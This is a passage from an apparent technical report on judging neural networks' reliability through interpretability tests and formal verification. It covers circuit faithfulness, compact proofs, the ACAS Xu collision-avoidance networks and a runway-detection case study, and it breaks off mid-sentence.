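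Even when the algorithm is known, different tests can give different answers about which connections belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled directly from a written program. One computes what share of the letters so far are "x", and it has a connection that supplies only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero removes that information, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so it seems not to belong. Zeroing tests what the model needs in order to work at all, while replacement tests what makes its answers differ between inputs. Replacement is usually more relevant for narrow deployment, and the replacement values should come from inputs in the operational domain.

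The score also depends on the choice of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested small circuits, with 5% of the model's connections, on several versions of the name task. One circuit, found on sentences with two people, scored only 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. GPT-2 small's success rate also varies with the set-up. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its version of the task, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% by comparing only the two names.

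### Several accounts that all pass

More than one diagnosis of a network can pass the same tests perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and answer 1 if either holds.

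The team found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for both algorithms.

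The problem grew with network size. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it allows people to predict and control the network. This seems right for an assessor if the competing accounts predict the same outputs throughout the operational domain. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added in training, so accounts that correctly predict the network's output on all four must predict the same failures. But an X-ray classifier will receive images that nobody has tested, and two accounts that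 make the same predictions on the test images may make different ones on those. Simplicity did not single out one account in these experiments, so the assessor needs an input on which the accounts' predictions differ.

### Misleading directions and unstable features

Interventions can also mislead when an analyst searches for a direction that represents a feature instead of patching a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and a small example illustrates their argument. Suppose a component of an X-ray classifier outputs two numbers, (u, t), and later layers ignore u but respond to t. The component outputs (1, 0) for an image with a marker and (−1, 0) for the same image without it. Since t is zero in both cases, the marker does not affect the later layers through this component.

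Now suppose the analyst patches along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The two outputs have lengths 0.71 and −0.71 along v, a difference of 1.41. Replacing the second length with the first gives

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

Now t is 1, and the later layers respond as if the marker had appeared. The patch used a difference in u, which does not affect those layers, to change t, which never varied. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the name task. They also found that editing a model's weights can change a fact in its answers even if those weights never stored that fact.

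*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition of an illusion would also rule out some intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method either. They used it elsewhere in GPT-2 small to find a direction for the position of the repeated name, and confirmed that direction with further experiments.

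The example suggests two such experiments. In the first, the analyst removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patches again. Here only t would remain, and patching it would change nothing because it is zero for both images. In the second, the analyst patches the whole component, which gives (1, 0) and again has no effect. But this second experiment can miss a real effect if a backup component compensates for the change, so it is better to do both.

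A different weakness of features from dictionary learning is that they depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 atoms and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

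Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In a large study across models and types of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output. Many unstable features belonged to small groups of directions that reappeared with every seed but were divided up differently each time. An analyst can therefore train several dictionaries, rely on the features that recur, and compare the rest as groups. Still, the unstable features responded mainly to rare, superficial patterns in the text, so their effect could be weak overall but strong on the few inputs where such a pattern occurs. In an X-ray classifier, an unusual marker might be such a pattern.

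### Newer standards

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four families of methods, and none clearly met all three standards. They judged that sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and that attention maps fail on all three.

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluation, each with several possible measures:

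| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of the parts? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new seed, new settings or a paraphrase? | Agreement between features found with different seeds |
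| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance lost without the parts, and performance kept with only them |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better people predict outputs on held-out inputs when they have it |

They recommend comparing each method with simple baselines, such as random parts of the same size, and reporting all five dimensions instead of only the favourable ones. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. Resources are less of an obstacle when examining one network that does one job.

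A component can have a low necessity score even when the network relies on it. Switching off the name-mover heads, which normally do most of the copying, reduced GPT-2 small's lead by only 5%, giving them a necessity score of 0.05. Barez and colleagues recognise that redundancy often makes strict necessity hard to show.

None of the five dimensions specifically requires the analyst to predict failures on new kinds of input. The prediction task under human interpretability comes closest, but a held-out set may contain only the kinds of input the analyst has already studied.

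### Predicting failures in advance

For an assessor, the most valuable test of a diagnosis is whether it correctly predicts failures that the test set does not contain. A correct prediction is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the failure would be surprising if the diagnosis were wrong. The developer can also use the prediction immediately, by fixing the weakness or excluding those inputs from the operational domain. Lee and colleagues likewise call prediction the strongest form of evaluation.

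Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating the right name should cause errors. They tested passages in which John and Mary go to the store, a middle sentence mentions Mary again, and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right answer is Mary. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the middle sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the prediction errors did not come from adding a sentence alone.

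The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but not its size. Both names now occur twice, so a program that followed the three steps literally would discard both, guess, and be wrong about half the time. The model did much better than that, so it must use something the steps leave out. Wang and colleagues report that the inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover. They add that someone could have found these failures without the circuit, given enough effort.

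Gao and colleagues also correctly predicted that their sparse model would fail on long nested lists. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied such predictions across 270 small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained the networks to judge strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. When tested on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but closes a bracket before opening it, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few judged the new strings by the first bracket alone, which they had not done on ordinary ones.

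Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow by checking, on ordinary strings alone, whether it had attention heads that marked the places where nesting broke down. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But when the team disabled the heads, they found that some types had made the networks less likely to follow that rule. An internal pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of a behaviour without causing it.

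This complicates the case for causal tests, but an assessor should still use them. Li and colleagues established the link by comparing many networks, which a developer with only one cannot do without training more. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that causal features predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal ones, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who used a model's attention patterns to design an input to mislead it, much as a visual illusion misleads a person.

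These cases are few, and those described here in detail involve small models or simple tasks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Agents act over many steps, and the mechanisms behind their failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown, which is a reason to keep the job narrow. A correct prediction also does not show that the network has no other weaknesses. Ruling out failures across a whole region of inputs requires a verifier.

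### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does the report name the exact weights, the behaviour and the range of inputs? Did the analysts run the tests on the version that will go into use?
2. Which rival procedures did the analysts consider, and which inputs would tell them apart?
3. For each main step, did they write down the expected effect of an intervention before making it? Did they compare it with the effect of changing random parts of the same size?
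4. Do they state how they switched parts off, and does the result hold under at least one other reasonable method? Do they give the worst individual cases as well as the average?
5. Did anyone deliberately search for backups and for sets of parts that expose the circuit as incomplete?
6. If the account depends on a direction found by search, does the effect remain after removing whatever later layers ignore?
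7. If it depends on a learned dictionary, which of the features reappear with other random seeds?
8. Did the analysts record specific predicted failures, with expected error rates and matched controls, before anyone tested those inputs? Did someone else run the test?
9. Could a tester who had not seen the diagnosis find the same failures with similar effort?
10. How many failures have turned up that the diagnosis did not predict, and did the analysts revise it afterwards? If so, the revised version needs new predictions of its own.

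## Proving what the network will do

A verifier can prove or disprove a claim about every input in a stated region at once. The user supplies the network, a condition on the inputs and a description of an unacceptable output. The verifier then looks for an input that meets the condition and produces such an output. It either finds one, called a counterexample, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer, usually because it runs out of time.

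With the X-ray classifier, a user could take one healthy patient's image, let the pixels in one corner take any values, keep the rest fixed, and define a positive result for COVID-19 as unacceptable. A proof would show that nothing in that corner, whether a marker, an arrow or random noise, could produce that result. The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues tested only one marker at a time. The proof would not cover other patients' images.

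### Bounds and cases

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying by fixed weights and adding, which is easy to reason about. The function that each neuron applies to the result is harder to reason about. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero.

Suppose a network has one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The output is their sum, and the user wants a proof that it never exceeds 1.5.

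The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other, and the method does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is −x. The output cannot exceed 1 in either case, so the property holds. This method can scale poorly, because n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

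Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Their sum is therefore at most

(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves the property without splitting into cases. In a deep network, this method, called *linear bound propagation*, carries such lines through each layer, and the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up. If the final bound is too loose, the verifier uses *branch and bound*. It splits one neuron into its two cases, recomputes the bounds for each, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

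### Collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made verification practical for networks of a few hundred neurons. Earlier specialised tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues also proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their program extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It let neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then corrected them one at a time. It split a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary, and many neurons never needed splitting.

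They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a table in which the system's designers had stored the best advice they had computed for each possible encounter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version of this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer offers about 512 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and receives five numbers that describe the encounter, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction. Its output is either advice to turn or a notice that there is no conflict.

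Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report it when the aircraft is close and on a collision course. Some of the original proof attempts took days, and others did not finish. Annual competitions for verifiers now include the same 186 problems, with a time limit of 116 seconds each.

Properties like these do not show that a network agrees with the whole table. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, use a cruder method to ensure that agreement. They run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. On simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance tables, the networks got at least 97%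 of the points right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one, and it agreed with them at every grid point.

Real distances and directions fall between the grid points, where this check proves nothing by itself. An earlier version by other researchers used verifiers to check 304,000 continuous boxes instead, and stored a correction for each box they could not confirm. But it covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value for the time until the aircraft are closest. Both versions need a table that already gives the right answer for every input, and hardly any other neural network task has one.

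### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN placed first among 13 tools. The tool runs on graphics processors and combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It adjusts its bounding lines to make the final bound as tight as possible, and accounts for each split when it computes the bounds.

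The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change, so network size alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads per layer, and classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. Llama3-8B, the language model in which Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic, has 32 layers with 32 heads per layer.

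Most problems about images are about whether a small change to one image could alter the network's answer. Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of the competition's networks classifies 83.5% of its test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the test photographs, a verifier also proved that changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 could not produce a wrong answer. A similar network trained to withstand 8 steps classifies 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Even for networks trained in this way, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per task. For the hardest network, it failed on 14% of that network's tasks.

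Changes that matter in use can be harder to cover than changes in brightness. One set of problems concerns an indoor robot whose camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifiers are software, so they can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes artificial problems with known answers, and some of these problems have counterexamples that ordinary search rarely finds. An assessor who relies on a proof can reasonably ask how the tool did on such problems and run a second tool on the same question.

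### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

A verifier of this kind works from the weights and needs no account of how the network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an account could make proofs shorter. Their proofs concern accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than behaviour near one input.

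Each of 151 small transformers was trained from a different random seed to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a network on all of them. On average, the networks get 99.92% right.

The networks do the task in two steps. The attention head first gives each number a weight that depends on its size. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and neither its position nor the last number in the sequence makes much difference. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 20, 5, 22, 23, the number 23 gets about 76% of the attention, 22 gets 22% and 20 gets 2%, so the network answers 23. Sequences with several numbers just below the largest are hard. In 22, 22, 22, 23,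 the right answer gets only 53% of the attention, and a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change the output.

A proof here consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers use their account of the mechanism to design the program. If the account is wrong, the number is low, but it is still a valid lower bound on accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

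| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 0.9992 | 2^47, about 140 trillion |
| Check only simple sequences | 0.9531 | 2^25, about 34 million |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as one group | 0.702 | 2^21, about 2 million |
| The same, without a correction explained below | 0.349 | 2^21, about 2 million |

The proof that guarantees 0.9531 uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 22, 23, 10. The program checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 23, 10 and 22, 22, 23, 10. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original too, because the original mixes their effects. There are at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of three values. The program assumes the worst order of the numbers instead of trying every one.

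This reduces the work by a factor of about four million but loses some accuracy. Suppose the network fails on 22, 22, 23, 10 but gets 5, 22, 23, 10 right. The program never runs the second sequence, so it has to count that sequence as a failure.

The shorter proof does not check every combination of three values. Since the attention head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest, the program groups these numbers together and treats each one as disturbing the output as much as the worst of them does. It bounds the effect of the last number separately, because that number can reach the output without passing through the attention head.

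Adding up separate worst cases loosens the bound because those cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. When the largest number is 40, the parts are 0 and 10, and when it is 50, they are 10 and 0. The lead is always 10, but a program that takes the lowest value of each part guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving one part's average for each largest number into the other part before looking for the worst case. This restores the lead of 10 in the example, and it raised the guarantee in their proofs from 0.349 to 0.702.

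The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for networks that more closely matched the account of how they worked. Some proofs treated attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, and these worked best for networks where that was closest to true.

These guarantees are weak evidence of reliability. A guaranteed accuracy of 0.9531 allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%. By the rule of three, about 64 random sequences without a failure would support the same limit with 95% confidence. The proof has no sampling error, but it is more useful as a test of the researchers' account of the mechanism. A program that checks so few cases could not prove an accuracy of 0.9531 unless the network had most of the structure they describe.

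### Small errors that may all point the same way

No account of how a network works matches the network exactly. Each one leaves out many small effects in which no one has recognised a pattern, and anyone writing a proof has to assume that these effects combine as badly as possible.

Suppose a network's right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained effects could each raise or lower that lead by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, the effects will mostly cancel and typically change the lead by about 1 point in total, so the network would almost always be right. But if all 100 lower the lead, it falls by 10 points and the network gets the answer wrong. A proof that cannot rule out this case cannot guarantee the right answer.

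Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices, and in the product one pattern is about 620 times as large as the next. This makes the product simple, and the researchers could prove useful bounds by computing enough of it. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that networks often contain noise that does not build up in practice, even though there is no short explanation for why it doesn't. If so, a better diagnosis alone would not make the proofs work.

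### Checking rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a dispute mentioned earlier, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of two contradictory accounts of one model. The dispute concerns networks that combine rearrangements. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network has to name the single shuffle that gives the same result as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so there are 14,400 pairs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on this task and tried to turn the competing accounts into proofs.

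One earlier account was that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the two matrices, but it did not explain how the neurons do the multiplication. The other was that each neuron treats certain groups of shuffles alike and helps rule out some answers. Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. In a typical circuit, five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space stand for the five cards, and each shuffle moves the points onto one another. As a result, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two shuffles the network received, so an ideal network of this kind that gets one pair right will get every pair right.

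The program builds the ideal network from the real one's weights and runs it once. It then computes, for each pair, how far the real scores could be from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 8 points in the ideal network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 5, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by as much as 9, the program counts the pair as a failure.

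The program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, although running every pair showed that these networks were accurate too. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee did not fit their account. In some, for example, part of the expected set of neurons was missing. They also built a proof from the account based on groups of shuffles, and it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

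Causal interventions had been less decisive. Researchers had used several to support the account based on groups of shuffles, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence for an account, though failing to prove one is weaker evidence against it, because the attempted proof may have used worst-case assumptions more often than necessary.

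This suggests a way to choose among networks with equal test scores. The developer could train several, attempt the proof for each, and deploy one for which it succeeds. The others may be just as accurate, but nobody can explain their accuracy as fully.

### Attempts to scale up

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a learned dictionary. A *crosscoder* is like a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The proof compares this description with the real activations, layer by layer. Write εₗ for the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ for the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and eₗ for the new error that arises in the layer. Then

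εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + eₗ.

The bound on the worst-case error can grow quickly with depth. If each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the errors it receives, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the neuron's response to all of them together differs from the sum of its responses to each. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap, which raised the share to 60% with essentially no loss in reconstruction accuracy. The method gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but no guarantee for the whole model, so for now it is more useful for finding where a dictionary fails to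 explain the model than for certifying the model.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of techniques from physics, to networks. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and renormalisation helps physicists work out which fine details they can average away. Similar techniques for networks would let an analyst leave out small features and bound their combined influence, which would directly address the problem of unexplained noise. The proposal is a research agenda and has not yet produced such a bound. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks strictly fit the physical theory, and they allow that the result may be a warning sign for when details matter instead of a guarantee.

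### Estimates instead of proofs

Another option, which Gross and colleagues suggest, is to calculate what is typical instead of the worst case. A *mechanistic estimate* uses a network's weights to calculate its average behaviour without running it on samples. Where the analyst knows of no connection between two effects, the calculation can treat them as independent. In the example with 100 small effects, this would give a total of about 1 instead of 10.

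For a single neuron, a formula can replace sampling. If the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Estimating the same average from random samples takes four times as many samples to halve the error.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks with wide layers and random weights. It leaves open whether the method can match sampling for very deep or narrow networks, and how to extend it to trained networks. Trained networks are harder because training creates connections that the estimate has to take into account, and finding them will probably require a record of how the weights changed during training. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and for X-rays there is no such formula,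 only image files.

An estimate would not rule out a failure either. It could be badly wrong if two effects the analyst treated as independent had a common cause. Unlike a test score, however, it would use the network's structure, so it might detect failures too rare to show up in a sample.

### Certifying that a circuit matches its network

Compact proofs are meant to guarantee that a network's answers are right. A more modest aim is to prove a circuit's faithfulness, which the earlier studies measured only on samples of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves it for every input in a continuous region.

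Researchers copy the circuit, replace the parts of the network missing from this copy with constant values, and connect the copy to the same input as the full network. The two form one larger network with two sets of outputs. The verifier, in this case alpha-beta-CROWN, then has to determine whether any input in the region can make the two sets of outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

Their program finds a circuit by starting with the full network and removing one part at a time. After each removal, the verifier checks whether agreement is still certain, and the program puts the part back if it isn't. The researchers compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement only on sampled inputs. They used image networks of the kind used in the verification competitions. In the network for handwritten digits, each part was a neuron, and in the others it was a filter, which looks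 for one pattern across the whole image. The regions contained all images within a small change of the given ones.

| Images | Sampled method: circuits that held across the region | Sampled method: average size | Certified method: average size | Certified method: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 parts | 19.2 parts | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
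| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport taxiways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled method took less than a second on average. All of the certified circuits held across their regions, but the search guarantees this because in the worst case it returns the full network. The small increase in circuit size is more informative. The certified circuits had at most three or four more parts than the sampled ones. On the taxiway images, they had one more part on average and always held, while the sampled circuits rarely did.

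Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score can also depend on the constants that replace the missing parts. Hadad and colleagues therefore add a second check, in which the missing parts can take any values they would have for some input in the region. Of the circuits found by setting the missing parts to zero or to their averages, between 33% and 63% passed this stricter check. Finding circuits that were guaranteed to pass took between 3 and 90 minutes on average.

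Removing parts one at a time can leave a circuit larger than it needs to be. Suppose three parts compute b, a and a, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of a cancel, so the output is always b. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of a leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, checking both questions together prevents this problem. Adding parts to a faithful circuit then never makes it unfaithful, and the one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit that would become unfaithful if any set of parts were removed.

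A certified circuit is a smaller network, and an analyst still has to work out what it computes. The certificate would let the analyst do this without worrying that the omitted parts matter within the region. Other circuits may also qualify, since Méloux and colleagues found many valid circuits in tiny networks. If the X-ray classifier relies on markers, a faithful circuit will rely on them too.

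### What the proof assumes

A verifier checks only the property the user wrote down, which can be as wrong as the spoiler rule in the Warsaw accident. The properties of the collision-avoidance networks are sensible, but a network could satisfy all ten and still give poor advice in encounters they do not cover. When the table serves as the specification, the proof shows that the network matches the table, including any mistakes in it.

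The assumed inputs matter as much. In the open-source table for horizontal collision avoidance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so perfect agreement with the table gives no assurance for an aircraft flying at 300. The study by Gross and colleagues averages accuracy over all sequences, weighting each equally. A guarantee of 0.9531 leaves about 790,000 sequences without assurance, and those might come up often in a job that mostly involved numbers close together.

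When researchers cannot define the relevant inputs directly, they sometimes use another network to define them. One set of competition problems concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The proposers attached an image generator to the controller, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variations in the scene. A proof can then cover a range of positions. But it holds only for images the generator can produce, so it would not cover wet tarmac if the generator never learned to produce images of it.

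The same difficulty arises with language, in a set of problems about small classifiers that screen messages to a chatbot, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether it is a machine. A language model turns each message into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers collect rewordings of one message and draw the smallest box that contains all of their lists, and the verifier must prove that the classifier gives every list in the box the same label. But the box may leave out a user's own wording or include a message with a different meaning. The proof also covers only the small classifier, since the language model that produces the lists is far too large for these tools.

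Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. This is one of several ways the deployed network can differ from the one the verifier checked.

Proofs are therefore most useful for networks with a few measurable inputs. An engineer can divide the full range of distances, angles and speeds into boxes, prove a property for each box, and have the system check in flight that its inputs are within range. The image proofs above cover only tiny regions around particular pictures, and a new patient's X-ray will almost certainly lie outside all of them. The share of test images with a proof is then a sample statistic, with the same limits as any other test score.

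## A worked case: a vision-based landing system

No verifier can yet cover the range of images an aircraft's camera may capture on approach to a runway, so evidence about a network that reads those images has to come partly from studying its internals. In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues at Stanford University published an analysis of a network they had trained to find the corners of a runway. They divided its internal features into those that depend on the style of the images and those that do not, then estimated how much the output relies on each kind. They also built a runtime monitor to reject doubtful outputs during flight.

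### Finding a runway to within two pixels

The network receives one image and outputs the positions of four runway corners. A separate program, which stores the runway's real dimensions, then searches for the camera position and angle from which the corners would appear at those points.

Small errors matter because a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position hundreds of metres off, mainly along the direction of flight. As a rough example, a runway 45 metres wide looks about 10 pixels wide from 4,000 metres if the camera captures a 60° view in 1,024 pixels. If the network places the corners 12 pixels apart, the width alone implies a distance of about 3,300 metres, nearly 700 metres too close. The full calculation uses all four corners, so the actual error would differ.

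The images come from a public collection of about 110,000 artificial views of major airports, which Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) built for *LARD 2.0*. They rendered the same aircraft positions in five programs. Valentin and colleagues used the images from four of these: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and the satellite maps of ArcGIS and Bing Maps. The same landing approach can therefore appear in four visual styles, always in good weather. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of the airports for testing, so no test runway appears in the training set.

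Valentin and colleagues cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway, as if an earlier stage had found it. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, where the image alone does not show which runway the network should locate. The team therefore painted a small square in the top-left corner of each of these images, red for the left runway, blue for the right or green for the centre.

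The network is a *vision transformer*, which divides the crop into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and computes an embedding of 384 numbers for each patch. The last step is very simple. For each corner k, the network multiplies every patch's embedding z_p by a list of learned weights w_k to get a score. It converts the 256 scores into shares α_pk that add up to 1, and predicts the corner's position as

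Σ_p α_pk c_p,

where c_p is the centre of patch p. If one patch gets 75% and its right-hand neighbour 25%, the predicted corner is 3.5 pixels to the right of the first patch's centre. This lets the network locate a corner more finely than the width of a patch, but it also makes the answer sensitive. Moving just 1.5% of the weight to a patch ten columns away shifts the corner by about two pixels.

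On test images, the median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues consider the median typically acceptable and attribute the higher mean to images in which the runway is heavily obscured or partly out of frame. But with a median of 1.9, nearly half of the test images had an average corner error above two pixels.

### Sorting the atoms into content and style

To see what the embeddings contain, the team used K-SVD, a form of dictionary learning that describes each embedding with a fixed maximum number of atoms. They learned 512 atoms and allowed up to eight per embedding. Atom j has direction d_j and strength x_j.

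They fitted this dictionary to about 237,000 embeddings from the 47,472 test images, taking one summary embedding and the four most heavily weighted patches from each image. The atoms accounted for over 90% of the variation in a held-out batch. They then used the same atoms to describe all 12 million patches, most of which show background.

The team fitted the dictionary to the same test images on which it then studied the atoms, so the dictionary may describe a new airport less well. Fitting to test images did not lower the reported pixel errors, because the dictionary played no part in training the network. The 90% figure also gives little information about the background patches, which the team did not select for fitting.

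Valentin and colleagues call an atom *contentful* if it is active at similar rates in all four image sources, and *stylistic* otherwise. They reason that runway edges and markings appear in every source, while a particular texture or colour palette appears in only one or two. For atom j and source s, let p_js be the share of patches on which the atom is active. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation,

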